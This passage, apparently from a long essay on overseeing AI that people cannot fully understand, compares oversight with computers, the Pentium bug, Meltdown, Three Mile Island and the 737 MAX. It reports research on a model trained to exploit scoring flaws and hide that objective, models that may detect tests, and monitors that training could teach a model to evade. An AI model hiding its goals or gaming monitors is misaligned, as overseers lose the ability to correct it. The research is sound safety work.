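The comparison between grids and groups of people is only an analogy, since computer scientists have proved that certain grids are universal but nobody has proved the same about groups of people. It also concerns what a group can achieve, not what any member understands. A grid can compute the right answer even though no single cell understands it. Similarly, a society might work out what an AI system was doing without anyone being able to explain it to the official who had to approve the system.

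### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, makes the bolder claim that humans are "universal explainers", able to explain anything that can be explained. In a passage of his book *The Beginning of Infinity* that *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* reproduces, he replies to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch argues that if humans fall short only in speed and memory, they can make up the difference with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. If they fall short in some way that more speed and memory could not fix, he argues, then the world is not explicable, and he considers believing that equivalent to believing in the supernatural.

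Deutsch developed the argument in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said people could speed up their own thinking with any technology that made a computer faster than the brain. He does not think specialised parts of the brain would be an obstacle, because an artificial device could send the same signals. He even guesses that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a fully human intellect, though he thinks making them would be highly immoral. On this view, the gap between ape and human lies mostly in the brain's program, and an AI system with the same kind of program could understand the same things as a person.

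Deutsch's claim about the supernatural is the weaker half of his case. No chimpanzee can understand quantum theory, but that does not make the theory supernatural. If no human could understand some other theory, a more capable mind still could, and the world would be no less orderly. Deutsch can rule out such a theory only by assuming the point in dispute, that humans, unlike chimpanzees, have already passed the last threshold.

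Turing's result cannot settle whether a second gap is possible, because computational universality is too easy to achieve. A reader of DragonGod's post mentions the common rebuttal that an ant is also a universal computer in theory, yet nobody expects an ant to learn physics. One reply in the discussion is that universal learning depends on a brain's program, not its hardware. This seems right, and Deutsch also separates the ability to compute anything from the ability to explain anything. But nobody has defined universal learning precisely enough to prove that humans have it.

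A person can also carry out a calculation without understanding it. A reader of the post about Deutsch gives the example of himself in kindergarten, when he knew enough arithmetic to learn the rules of Boolean logic, the algebra of true and false behind computer circuits. He could have performed any operation in an advanced calculation without knowing why he was doing it. An overseer who checks a superintelligence's argument line by line may likewise be able to confirm that each step follows the rules without understanding what the argument is for.

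### When an explanation takes too long

Deutsch accepts that some problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities (the travelling salesman problem), would take longer to solve than the universe will last. Hanson sets a similar condition in *Incomprehensible Minds* (1998), where he writes that people can understand almost anything important "given enough of us and enough time". An overseer may have too few people and too little time to meet that condition.

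Barak and Edelman describe a chess move that sacrifices the queen, where the only explanation may be an enormous tree of replies and counter-replies. Suppose an AI system proposes a plan like this. Events can go three ways at each turn, and the plan includes a response to each. After *n* turns there are 3ⁿ possible courses of events, and explaining the plan means checking that it works in all of them. Each check is easy. A person working 2,000 hours a year does one a minute, while a computer does a billion a second.

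| Turns | Courses of events | One person | A million people | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59,049 | 6 months | 1 minute | Under a thousandth of a second |
| 15 | 14 million | 120 years | 15 minutes | About a hundredth of a second |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 29,000 years | 58 working hours | 3.5 seconds |
| 30 | 206 trillion | 1.7 billion years | 1,700 years | 57 hours |
| 60 | 4.2 × 10²⁸ | 3.5 × 10²³ years | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ years | 1.3 trillion years |

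One person would need more than a lifetime to check a plan with fifteen turns, and even ten turns are too many if the decision is due tomorrow morning. A million people could check twenty turns in a week and a half, but each would have checked only about 3,500 courses of events, and none would understand the whole plan. At thirty turns, only the computer can finish in time, so the overseer has to trust it. At sixty turns, the computer can't finish in time either, and a superintelligence that had to check every case would probably do little better. The difference between human and machine therefore matters most for plans of intermediate length, which the machine can check in time but people cannot.

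This example is a worst case because the tree has no pattern that would shorten the explanation. Most real explanations are much shorter than a list of everything that could happen. An engineer does not test a bridge against every combination of lorries, because a bridge that can carry the heaviest load can usually carry the lighter ones. Overseers could reject any plan that came without a short explanation, though they would lose some good plans.

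People can also run out of time to work out something that has a short explanation. One reader of DragonGod's post imagines a medieval lord facing an enemy who knows how to make gunpowder. The lord's brain is as good as a modern person's, and a willing teacher could explain the recipe in an afternoon. But the enemy has no reason to teach him, and he has to respond to the explosions before he has worked out what causes them.

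Even if a superintelligent AI were willing to teach humans, they might learn slowly. In Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026), the scientists Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer compare such an AI to an alien species that lands on Earth already knowing what human scientists hope to discover. They suggest that learning what the aliens know might take generations. DragonGod similarly expects AI to solve some problems in a reasonable time that would take humans centuries, but doubts that it will solve any that humans never could. An explanation that would take people a century to understand wouldn't help an overseer who has to decide this year.

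### Limits that nobody can list

If humans are universal explainers, ordinary people should be able to learn what physicists learn. Patel asked Deutsch about a literacy survey in which more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level, where people cannot do basic tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch said these adults could learn about quantum computing. He attributes the differences to culture and interest, apart from cases such as brain damage. Many of his relatives had never wanted to speak another language but learned one quickly when they had to emigrate.

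Patel replied that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of 0.8. Deutsch suggested that some unidentified trait might lead adults to treat such twins alike.

The survey measured what those adults had learned, not what they could have learned with years of good teaching. The twin findings are harder for Deutsch to explain, because an unidentified trait could account for almost any result. But the inherited differences in test scores might still reflect how quickly people learn, which he could accept.

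Another reader of DragonGod's post asked at what IQ universality begins, and why ten points fewer would remove it when ten points more would only save time. If there is no sharp boundary, universality comes in degrees, and a future mind might have more of it than any human does.

Nobody can test the claim by listing ideas that humans cannot have. Someone in the same discussion wrote that nothing seemed to be beyond a sufficiently motivated human with enough time, and another reader asked what a human would observe if something were. Presumably people would notice some stubborn puzzles but nothing else unusual. Conitzer thinks quantum physics may be a sign of such a limit, because people have made little progress towards understanding it intuitively in the century since its development. Yet physicists use it to predict the results of experiments very accurately, and engineers use it to design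 lasers. They lack an intuitive picture of it, but they don't need one for most practical purposes.

Conitzer uses his comparison with ants because no human can describe an option that humans could not have dreamed of. He tells it through invented memoirs by the humans who serve the ants. In one memoir, the humans get satisfaction from spearing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them next to the colonies. The anteaters eat some of the ants before being killed. Nobody can explain this to the ants, because they have no concept of a farm.

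In another memoir, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise. When a deadly fungus spreads, they lead infected ants away from their colonies but are not allowed to develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. Another group of humans sets up a council to decide what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. The council cannot ask the ants, and its members disagree.

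The rule about recognisable actions is the most relevant to control. It forbids anteater farms even though the ants don't know what a farm is, but it also forbids the drug that could have saved them. Conitzer adds that the rule might fail as a safeguard too, because the humans could lead ants towards an anteater in order to kill it at the last moment. Overseers can thus try to keep a system within limits they understand without understanding everything it might do outside them. If the limits hold, the overseers lose any help that the limits rule out.

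The story assumes the kind of gap that Vinding and Hanson deny, since ants have no abstract concepts and humans do. People would recognise an anteater farm at once. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi paid a reward for each rat's tail, then discovered that some residents were breeding rats. Anyone who knows about this case has the concept of creating a problem to earn the reward for solving it, and can look for the same trick in a machine not yet built.

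Conitzer considers a similar reply, that a superintelligence might understand every subject only about as well as a talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study, or as several generations could by working together. People could then still contribute to its decisions, with a lot of effort and help. He does not see how anyone could be confident of this, because it requires that humans can learn everything important. Vinding and Deutsch give reasons for optimism but do not prove that humans can, and Conitzer's ants illustrate the possibility that they can't but are not evidence for it.

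### Nature, goals, plans and consequences

Understanding a superintelligence could mean understanding its general nature, its goals, a particular plan or the consequences of that plan. The chimpanzee comparison is weakest for general nature. A chimpanzee has no idea that humans have cells, laws or savings, whereas AI developers know that their system is a program that runs on chips, needs electricity and can exist in many copies. They also know in general terms how rewards can lead to deception. Control requires much of this knowledge. To stop a system, people have to know where its copies are running, and to limit it, they have to know what it can reach.

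Chimpanzees are better at understanding goals. In a 2004 study by the psychologist Josep Call and colleagues, chimpanzees were more patient with a person who tried and failed to give them food than with one who held it back on purpose. People might find an AI system's goals harder to judge, because the system could conceal them and developers cannot yet read them reliably from its weights. The obstacle would be a lack of access to the goals, not necessarily a lack of the concepts needed to understand them. An intelligence agency can misjudge a spy's loyalty even though everyone there knows what loyalty is. Control includes setting a system's goals, so overseers need evidence that the system has adopted the goals they intended or, without that evidence, limits that work whatever its goals are.

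If Hanson and Deutsch are right, people could eventually follow any explanation, so the chimpanzee comparison fails for plans in principle. In practice it still holds when the explanation is too long, comes too late or never comes. Guarding against a hostile system's plan is harder than following a friendly system's plan, because the hostile system will not explain it. But control does not require understanding every plan. A bank manager can refuse a loan because the applicant's scheme makes no sense to her, even if she cannot find the flaw, as long as she has the authority and the time to refuse. To refuse only the bad schemes, she would have to understand more, as would the tax adviser's client.

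People can understand a plan completely and still miss its consequences. In the 1930s manufacturers began to use chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators because the chemicals were not flammable and had low toxicity. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not work out that CFCs would damage the ozone layer until 1974. A similar problem could arise even with a superintelligence whose goals were known. Another contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* points out that people might know it aimed to create as much pleasure as possible but be unable to work out what kind of universe would result.

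A superintelligence would presumably foresee more than people do, but not everything. Barak and Edelman argue that many real systems are chaotic, so beyond some point even a very capable forecaster does no better than simple rules of thumb. Control over consequences therefore also depends on noticing harm and reversing it. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut CFC production, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. They could wait for evidence because the damage was gradual. If the harm from a plan would be sudden or permanent, overseers have to judge the plan beforehand, and refusing it may also be dangerous if the problem it addresses cannot wait, as with the ants' fungus.

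## The computer, a machine no one understands in full

People control ordinary computers in the full sense of the word. They choose what a computer works on, limit which files a program can open, overrule its results and switch it off. But nobody understands a whole computer, from the spreadsheet on the screen down to the billions of transistors in the processor. The computer is therefore one of the strongest examples in support of the argument that people can control what they do not fully understand.

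### One addition, from spreadsheet to transistor

Suppose someone enters a formula in a spreadsheet to add a cell containing 3 to a cell containing 1. Several levels of machinery are at work before a 4 appears:

1. The spreadsheet program reads the formula, finds the two numbers and adds them. Its programmers wrote this step in a programming language, with an ordinary plus sign.
2. A compiler, a program that translates programming languages for machines, turned the plus sign into a machine instruction. This is a pattern of bits (zeros and ones) that makes the processor add two stored numbers.
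3. The processor lines up the digits of the two numbers and sends them to an adder circuit. In binary, 3 is 011 and 1 is 001. The adder works from the right, as a child does on paper. One and one make two, so the first column gives 0 and carries 1. The second column also gives 0 and carries 1, and the third gives 1. The result is 100, which is 4.
4. Each column of the adder consists of a few logic gates. A NAND gate, for example, outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. Nine NAND gates are enough for one column.
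5. A NAND gate usually consists of four transistors, tiny switches that turn on or off according to a voltage.

At each level, people work through an interface, the set of inputs, outputs and guaranteed behaviors that lets them use a part without looking inside it. A programmer has to know that a plus sign adds, and a gate designer has to know when a transistor switches on, but neither needs the other's knowledge. A command at the top has a predictable effect at the bottom as long as every level works as its interface specifies.

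Engineers can also replace what is behind an interface. Intel's 1993 Pentium processor divided numbers twice as fast as its predecessor because it used a different method, as the engineer Ken Shirriff explains in *Intel's $475 million error* (2024). It still ran people's old programs.

Every abstraction leaves out details, and sometimes those details affect the user in unexpected ways. This is called a leak. In a small example, the usual binary format for fractions cannot hold 0.1 exactly, so a program that adds 0.1 and 0.2 typically gets 0.30000000000000004. Spreadsheets usually hide the error by rounding the numbers they display.

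### More cases than anyone could test

Processors also add 64-bit whole numbers. There are 2¹²⁸ pairs of such numbers, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tested a billion billion pairs a second would need about eleven trillion years to test them all. Engineers can still establish that an adder is right for every pair, because every column works the same way. Each column receives one bit from each number and a carry from the column to its right, so it has only eight possible inputs.

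| First bit | Second bit | Carry in | Total | Carry out | Sum bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

An engineer can check all eight rows. In each one, the total equals the sum bit plus twice the carry out.

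An argument from each column to the next does the rest. Let Aₙ and Bₙ be the numbers formed by the rightmost n bits of the two inputs, Sₙ the number formed by the rightmost n bits of the answer, and cₙ the carry that comes out of those n columns. The claim is that

Aₙ + Bₙ = Sₙ + 2ⁿcₙ.

Before the first column, everything is zero and the claim is true. Suppose it is true after n columns. The next column brings in one new bit from each input, aₙ and bₙ, each worth 2ⁿ. By the table, aₙ + bₙ + cₙ = sₙ + 2cₙ₊₁, where sₙ is the new sum bit. So

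Aₙ₊₁ + Bₙ₊₁ = Sₙ + 2ⁿ(aₙ + bₙ + cₙ) = Sₙ + 2ⁿsₙ + 2ⁿ⁺¹cₙ₊₁ = Sₙ₊₁ + 2ⁿ⁺¹cₙ₊₁.

The claim is then also true after n + 1 columns and, by repeating the step, after all 64. If the last column produces a carry, the answer needs a 65th bit, and the processor has to signal this separately.

Eight checks and a few lines of algebra can thus replace 10³⁸ tests, but only if every column in the actual chip matches the table, the wires connect each carry to the right place, and the circuit has enough time to finish. A carry may have to pass through every column, as it does when someone adds 1 to 99,999 by hand. To save time, designers of fast processors use circuits that work out several carries at once, and they have to show that these circuits produce the same carries as the slow version.

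### Where to draw the boundaries

Breaking a system into parts does not by itself make it easy to understand. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, the computer scientist David Parnas (1972) compared two ways of dividing up a small indexing program. The program takes lines of text, makes new versions of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order, so a reader can look up a line under any of its words.

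The conventional division had one module for each step (reading, shifting, sorting and printing) and another to run them in order. Nearly all these modules depended on how the program stored text in memory. If the programmers decided to stop packing four characters into each unit of memory, they would have to change every module. In Parnas's alternative, each module hid one design decision from the rest. A single module stored the text, and the others obtained characters from it by giving a line, a word and a position. The same change would then affect only the storage module.

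Parnas called this principle information hiding, and he applied it strictly. He counted it as a design error that his own shifting module specified the order of the shifted lines, because no other module needed to know that order. He also thought people could understand the second version one module at a time but the first only as a whole, though he called this a subjective judgement.

Parnas noted that the two versions could be identical once assembled. A processor needs only the code that runs. The module boundaries appear in other descriptions of the program, which people use to understand and change it.

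Some systems have useful boundaries even though nobody designed them. Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, described many of the complex systems in nature and society as "nearly decomposable", meaning that the components inside each part interact strongly, while the parts interact only weakly with one another. He imagined a perfectly insulated building with good walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room evens out within hours, but the differences between rooms take days to disappear. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how temperatures will change throughout the building. In the short run, each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run only its overall state affects them.

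Simon used a story about two watchmakers to explain why such systems are common. Each makes watches with 1,000 parts. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the telephone. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of those into a watch, so he loses little work when he is interrupted. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. Simon did not take the figure literally for living things, but he concluded that complex systems evolve much faster when they can build on stable intermediate forms.

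If Simon is right, a system can have parts that people can describe separately even if nobody designed it. Doctors can treat the heart as a pump, for example. But this is a tendency and may have exceptions. *The Architecture of Complexity by Simon, H. A. (1962)*, a set of notes on the paper, includes his warning that people might be largely unable to understand a complex system without such a structure, because analysing it would take more memory and calculation than they are capable of.

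### What users know and whom they rely on

Most users know less about machines than they think. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the "illusion of explanatory depth" in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, their participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then used it to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. For each of four items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation of how it worked, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism and read an expert's account. They then rated their understanding again.

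Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta), so general overconfidence cannot fully explain the result. Researchers have since found the illusion in children and experts too.

People may confuse being able to use a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker. They want instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio. According to *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, explaining one phenomenon can also expose an illusion of understanding about an unrelated one. Part of the drop in ratings may therefore occur because people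 become more modest about their knowledge in general, as well as because they find gaps in a particular explanation.

None of these experiments tested whether people could use the devices. Someone who cannot explain a zip can still do up a coat. Not knowing how a device works becomes a problem when it fails, because the user may not recognise the failure or know who could fix it.

Computer specialists divide this knowledge among themselves. A programmer who suspects a fault in the compiler can report it to the people who maintain it, and they can ask the chip maker about the processor. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, argues that scientists may not be so different from laypeople, whose explanations are coarse and full of gaps, and that science succeeds because scientists learn to use what others understand. The claim that no one understands a computer in full is therefore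 weaker than it sounds, because for almost every part, someone understands it or could work it out from the design.

Users also have to know where the specialists' knowledge ends. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that easy access to search engines and AI could strengthen the illusion of understanding, because people may confuse what they can look up with what they know. They may also mistake a shallow explanation from an outside source for a deep one.

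### Five wrong entries in a table

Intel's engineers had designed every part of the Pentium's division circuit, yet the chip sometimes gave wrong answers. In long division on paper, each digit of the answer has to be exactly right, but the Pentium's method allows negative digits, so the next step can correct a digit that is too high. For example, a 3 in the tens place followed by −1 in the units place makes 29. The processor therefore needs only a roughly correct digit, which it looks up in a table using the first few bits of the numbers.

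The method works in base four, with digits from −2 to 2. Let d be the divisor, p the amount still to be divided and q the digit from the table. The next step replaces p with 4(p − qd). If q is within 2/3 of p/d, the new p/d is at most 4 × 2/3 = 8/3 in size, which the table covers, so the step after that can proceed in the same way. This one rule about the table therefore guarantees that the whole division works, much as the eight rows do for the adder.

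When p/d is just under 8/3, the correct digit is 2, but five of the table's 2,048 entries held 0 instead. After a 0, the new ratio was almost 32/3, far outside the range, and later steps could not correct the error. The most famous example is 4195835 divided by 3145727. MathWorks' *Pentium Division Bug Revisited* gives the true answer as 1.33382044 and the Pentium's as 1.33373906, which is wrong from the fifth significant digit.

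Intel found the error in its own tests in May 1994 and quietly corrected the design. In October the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that his Pentium had miscalculated a reciprocal that his older computers got right. Intel's technical support dismissed his report, so he emailed magazines and colleagues, and the story reached the press. Intel estimated that a typical user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which made a competing processor, said it could happen every few days and stopped shipping Pentium computers. In December Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million.

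Shirriff mostly agrees with Intel about the practical risk and thinks Nicely may have been the only person to notice the error in actual use. Only about one in nine billion random divisions triggers it, but the numbers people divide are not random. In *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, Vaughan Pratt (2005) took whole numbers below 100, subtracted a millionth from each and divided them by one another. About one division in 400 had an error of at least one part in a million. Users with the wrong kind of data could therefore encounter errors far more often than the average rate suggests.

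Pratt also explains how such an error can survive testing. Engineers who believe that a program or circuit will never reach certain table entries have no reason to test them. A proof checked only by hand can add to the problem by making further checks seem unnecessary. The mathematician Alan Edelman calls the bug an easy mistake to make and a hard one to catch. In the following years, chip makers relied more on computers to check their proofs.

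Intel blamed a faulty script for leaving out the five entries. Shirriff examined the chip under a microscope and found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, in a pattern that suggests a mathematical mistake about where one region of the table should end. Intel's correction restored the missing values and also put a 2 in every unused cell, so the chip no longer depended on anyone correctly working out which cells a division could reach. The new table also needed about a third less circuitry.

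Customers and engineers could deal with the fault because it was easy to examine once someone had noticed it. The same two numbers gave the same wrong answer every time, and people could check the answer on other computers. Tim Coe, an engineer who did not own a Pentium, worked out how the chip divided numbers from other people's lists of wrong answers. He then used a Pentium in a shop to confirm his prediction about the famous pair of numbers.

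### Secrets behind a correct interface

The Pentium's divider did not meet its specification. Meltdown and Spectre, two weaknesses that researchers made public in January 2018, affected processors that computed the right answers. An operating system normally prevents programs from reading one another's memory or the memory of the kernel, the operating system's core. On the affected chips, an attacker could get around this protection.

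The cause was a time-saving technique in which a modern processor starts on later instructions before checking whether they are needed or whether the program is allowed to run them. If it should not have run them, it discards the results. As *MeltdownPrime and SpectrePrime* (2018) explains, this erases every effect that software is supposed to see but leaves traces in the hardware. In particular, recently used data stay in the cache, a small, fast memory, and a program can read them more quickly from there. By measuring how long reads took, an attacker could infer the secret data. According to *Meltdown* (2018), anyone able to run a program on a vulnerable processor could read the kernel's entire memory. Spectre instead made another program expose its own data in a similar way.

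The interface specification required correct results and no direct access to forbidden memory, and the processors met both requirements. It did not cover timing. An example from Simon shows how much such an omission can matter. A safe with ten dials of 100 settings each would take, on average, about fifty billion billion attempts to open by trial and error. If each dial clicks at the correct setting, the average falls to 500. The lock still opens only with the right combination, so anyone who tested that rule alone would find nothing wrong. Simon used the safe to explain how people solve problems, but the clicks would help a burglar in the same way.

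Software makers responded to Meltdown by giving the kernel a separate map of memory, so that a program could no longer reach the kernel's data while the processor was working ahead. *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* (2018) notes that this made the processor do extra work every time a program called on the kernel and returned. Programs and the kernel had previously shared a map to avoid that extra work.

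These weaknesses were dangerous because people went looking for them. The Pentium's fault appeared once in nine billion random divisions, but anyone who wanted a wrong answer could have used Coe's pair of numbers to get one every time. The processors had no goals that a leak would serve and did nothing to cause one, so engineers had to defend against outsiders but not against the chip.

### What carries over to a neural network

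Control through abstraction has relied on four conditions: engineers design the parts, the interfaces are stable, tests or arguments cover the parts' behavior, and the parts have no aims of their own. A trained neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, only partly meets these conditions.

A language model runs on ordinary chips, so each addition inside it is as reliable as one in a spreadsheet. Developers also design its architecture, such as the number of layers and how numbers pass between them. But training sets the weights, so developers do not decide what each one is for. In Parnas's terms, they have the version of the program that runs but not the versions that people would use to understand and change it. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts language models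 with Deep Blue, the chess program that IBM's programmers wrote by hand. People can inspect a piece of Deep Blue's code and see what it does and how it relates to the rest, but knowing a language model's architecture tells them almost nothing about what particular weights do.

The use of interfaces carries over better to AI models. Developers can freeze a model's weights, which gives them a fixed object to study, and they can limit the software and data the model can reach. But inside the model, each layer passes on long lists of numbers whose meanings nobody specified, and further training can change those meanings.

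Language models can be tested too, but the tests cover much less. A model reads text in pieces, often whole words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces, there are more possible prompts nine pieces long than there are pairs of 64-bit numbers. For the adder, a short argument extended the test results to all the untested cases. Nobody has a comparable argument that a model that answers one prompt well will answer the next one well. Unlike an adder, a model may also detect that it is being tested.

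Whether such models have aims is more disputed, but developers do train them to pursue goals over many steps. Engineers might therefore have to defend against the system itself as well as outsiders.

Despite these differences, a network may still have parts we can understand. Simon's argument gives some reason to hope so, because training also builds up abilities gradually and may produce stable pieces that later steps can use. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* makes a similar case from human minds. Some patients with amnesia tell the same joke word for word again and again, which suggests that a repeatable calculation produces it. The supplement takes its standard for a good explanation from the differential in a car. A description of the gears predicts precisely how they will turn, and it is easy to see where the description stops applying, for instance when the teeth wear down. The supplement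 concedes that a large language model may have no short and complete description, because the machinery behind one behaviour could be spread over a thousand places.

### The search for parts inside AI models

Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside trained networks. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable substitute built from features, patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how the features affected one another. One path estimated the size of the answer, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school, but this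 explanation did not match the mechanism they had traced.

Lindsey and colleagues also tested whether their explanations predicted the model's behaviour. One prompt asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. This is good evidence that they had found a real intermediate step. However, the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which is too few to vouch for the model as a whole, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse.

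In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported training small models to be easier to take apart. They fixed most of the weights at zero so that each part had few connections, and could then isolate compact circuits for simple tasks. One model kept track of nested brackets by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text. The researchers inferred that extra text would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and it did. Like the explanation of the car differential, theirs predicted where the mechanism would fail as well as how it worked. But setting so many weights to zero made the models less capable for their size, and the researchers had not found a way to make much larger models as easy to understand.

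An overseer may not need a complete explanation of a system to find a particular problem in it. In another experiment from March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in the scoring systems that developers use in training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective, and the team without that access did not. The result supports giving overseers this kind of access, though searching the training data helped as well as looking inside the model. The researchers also knew there was something to find, because they had planted the objective.

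More readable features are not always more useful. The same month, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that a popular method of extracting them did worse at detecting harmful requests than a simple statistical test on the model's raw activity. The team decided to put less effort into the method. The simpler test can be reliable without explaining how the model works.

In January 2026 Christina Lu and colleagues described a similarly coarse measure for a model's character. They compared a model's internal activity as it played many different roles and found a direction in that activity that tracked how closely the model kept to its usual role as a helpful assistant. Models that drifted from this role were more likely to give harmful answers. Keeping activity along this direction within its normal range roughly halved harmful responses to prompts designed to provoke them, with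 little loss of ability.

One number summarised a great deal of activity, like the single thermometer in each of Simon's rooms. One thermometer is enough because heat spreads through a room in a known way. But no one has shown that all harmful behaviour involves a drift away from the assistant's role, so a model could in principle do harm while the reading stayed normal. Training a model to keep the reading normal might make such cases more common, since it would reward any behaviour that did so, harmful or not.

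## Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX

People who run power stations and fly aircraft also depend on simplified descriptions, such as gauges, warning lights and manuals. An error or omission in one of these can do far more harm than a wrong digit in a spreadsheet. Such failures contributed to the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and to the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. Official investigators reconstructed these accidents in great detail.

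### A stuck valve and a misleading gauge

The reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, heated water under high pressure, which kept it from boiling. This water heated a second loop of water, which turned to steam and drove the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer kept the pressure steady, and a relief valve on top of the tank opened if the pressure rose too high.

Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps in the second loop stopped. The reactor water grew hotter and the relief valve opened. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. The valve and control rods had worked automatically and correctly, but the fuel was still producing heat and needed cooling. Five seconds later the valve should have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water began to escape.

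A light on the control panel led the operators to think the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The plant had added the light after a relief valve stuck open there a year earlier. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *three mile island incident summary 28 mar 79* lists the lack of a true position indicator among the root causes.

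A second simplification did more damage. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began injecting about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. No instrument showed directly how much water covered the core, so the operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer, which was rising. At first the level rose because the water was expanding as it warmed. A few minutes later the water began to boil, and steam in the reactor pushed more water up into the pressurizer. The gauge therefore read high while the system as a whole was losing water. The operators' training had taught them not to let the system fill completely, because its pressure would then be hard to control, so they cut the injection to less than 100 gallons a minute. The commission concluded that if they had left the pumps alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

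Other instruments gave better evidence of the valve's position. The temperature in the valve's drain pipe reached 285°F, and one emergency procedure listed 200°F as a sign of an open valve. But the operators were used to readings of nearly 200°F because of a small leak, and they thought the rest was heat left over from the valve's brief opening. More than 100 alarms sounded within minutes, and the printer that logged them fell more than an hour and a half behind.

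After two hours and 22 minutes, the operators closed a backup valve. By then part of the core was above the water. Engineers later examined the core and found that about half of it had melted. Almost all the dangerous radioactive material stayed inside the plant, much of it in a concrete containment building with walls four feet thick. One estimate at the time was 0.7 expected extra cancer deaths among the roughly two million people living within 50 miles.

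### Software that relied on one sensor

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled with its nose high, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could move the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS acted when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. It also made the MAX feel enough like its predecessor that pilots would not need simulator training. In its *2018 035 PK LQP Final Report* on the first crash, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found no information about MCAS in the flight manuals or the pilots' training.

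The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS relied on one. On 28 October 2018 a maintenance engineer fitted a replacement sensor to a Lion Air aircraft. It read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. On the next flight MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, until the crew used switches that cut electric power to the tail's motor. They flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the tail by hand. They reported faulty speed and altitude readings, but not their use of the switches or the stall warning that had lasted the whole flight.

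A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning. During one stretch of less than four minutes, MCAS activated 16 times, and the captain kept raising the nose again with a switch that moved the tail. He then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer corrected too little, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

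Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake and classed this as a "major" failure, less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", so the rules did not require a detailed study of the faults that could cause it. In the simulator, Boeing tested a tail movement of 0.6 degrees but not the 2.5 degrees that MCAS could command at low speed. It judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single one because it assumed that pilots would fully correct each one. The analysis also assumed, following official guidance, that pilots would respond within three seconds. On the fatal flight, the captain pulled back on the control column within two seconds of the first activation, but the tail kept moving for ten seconds before he used the switch to correct it.

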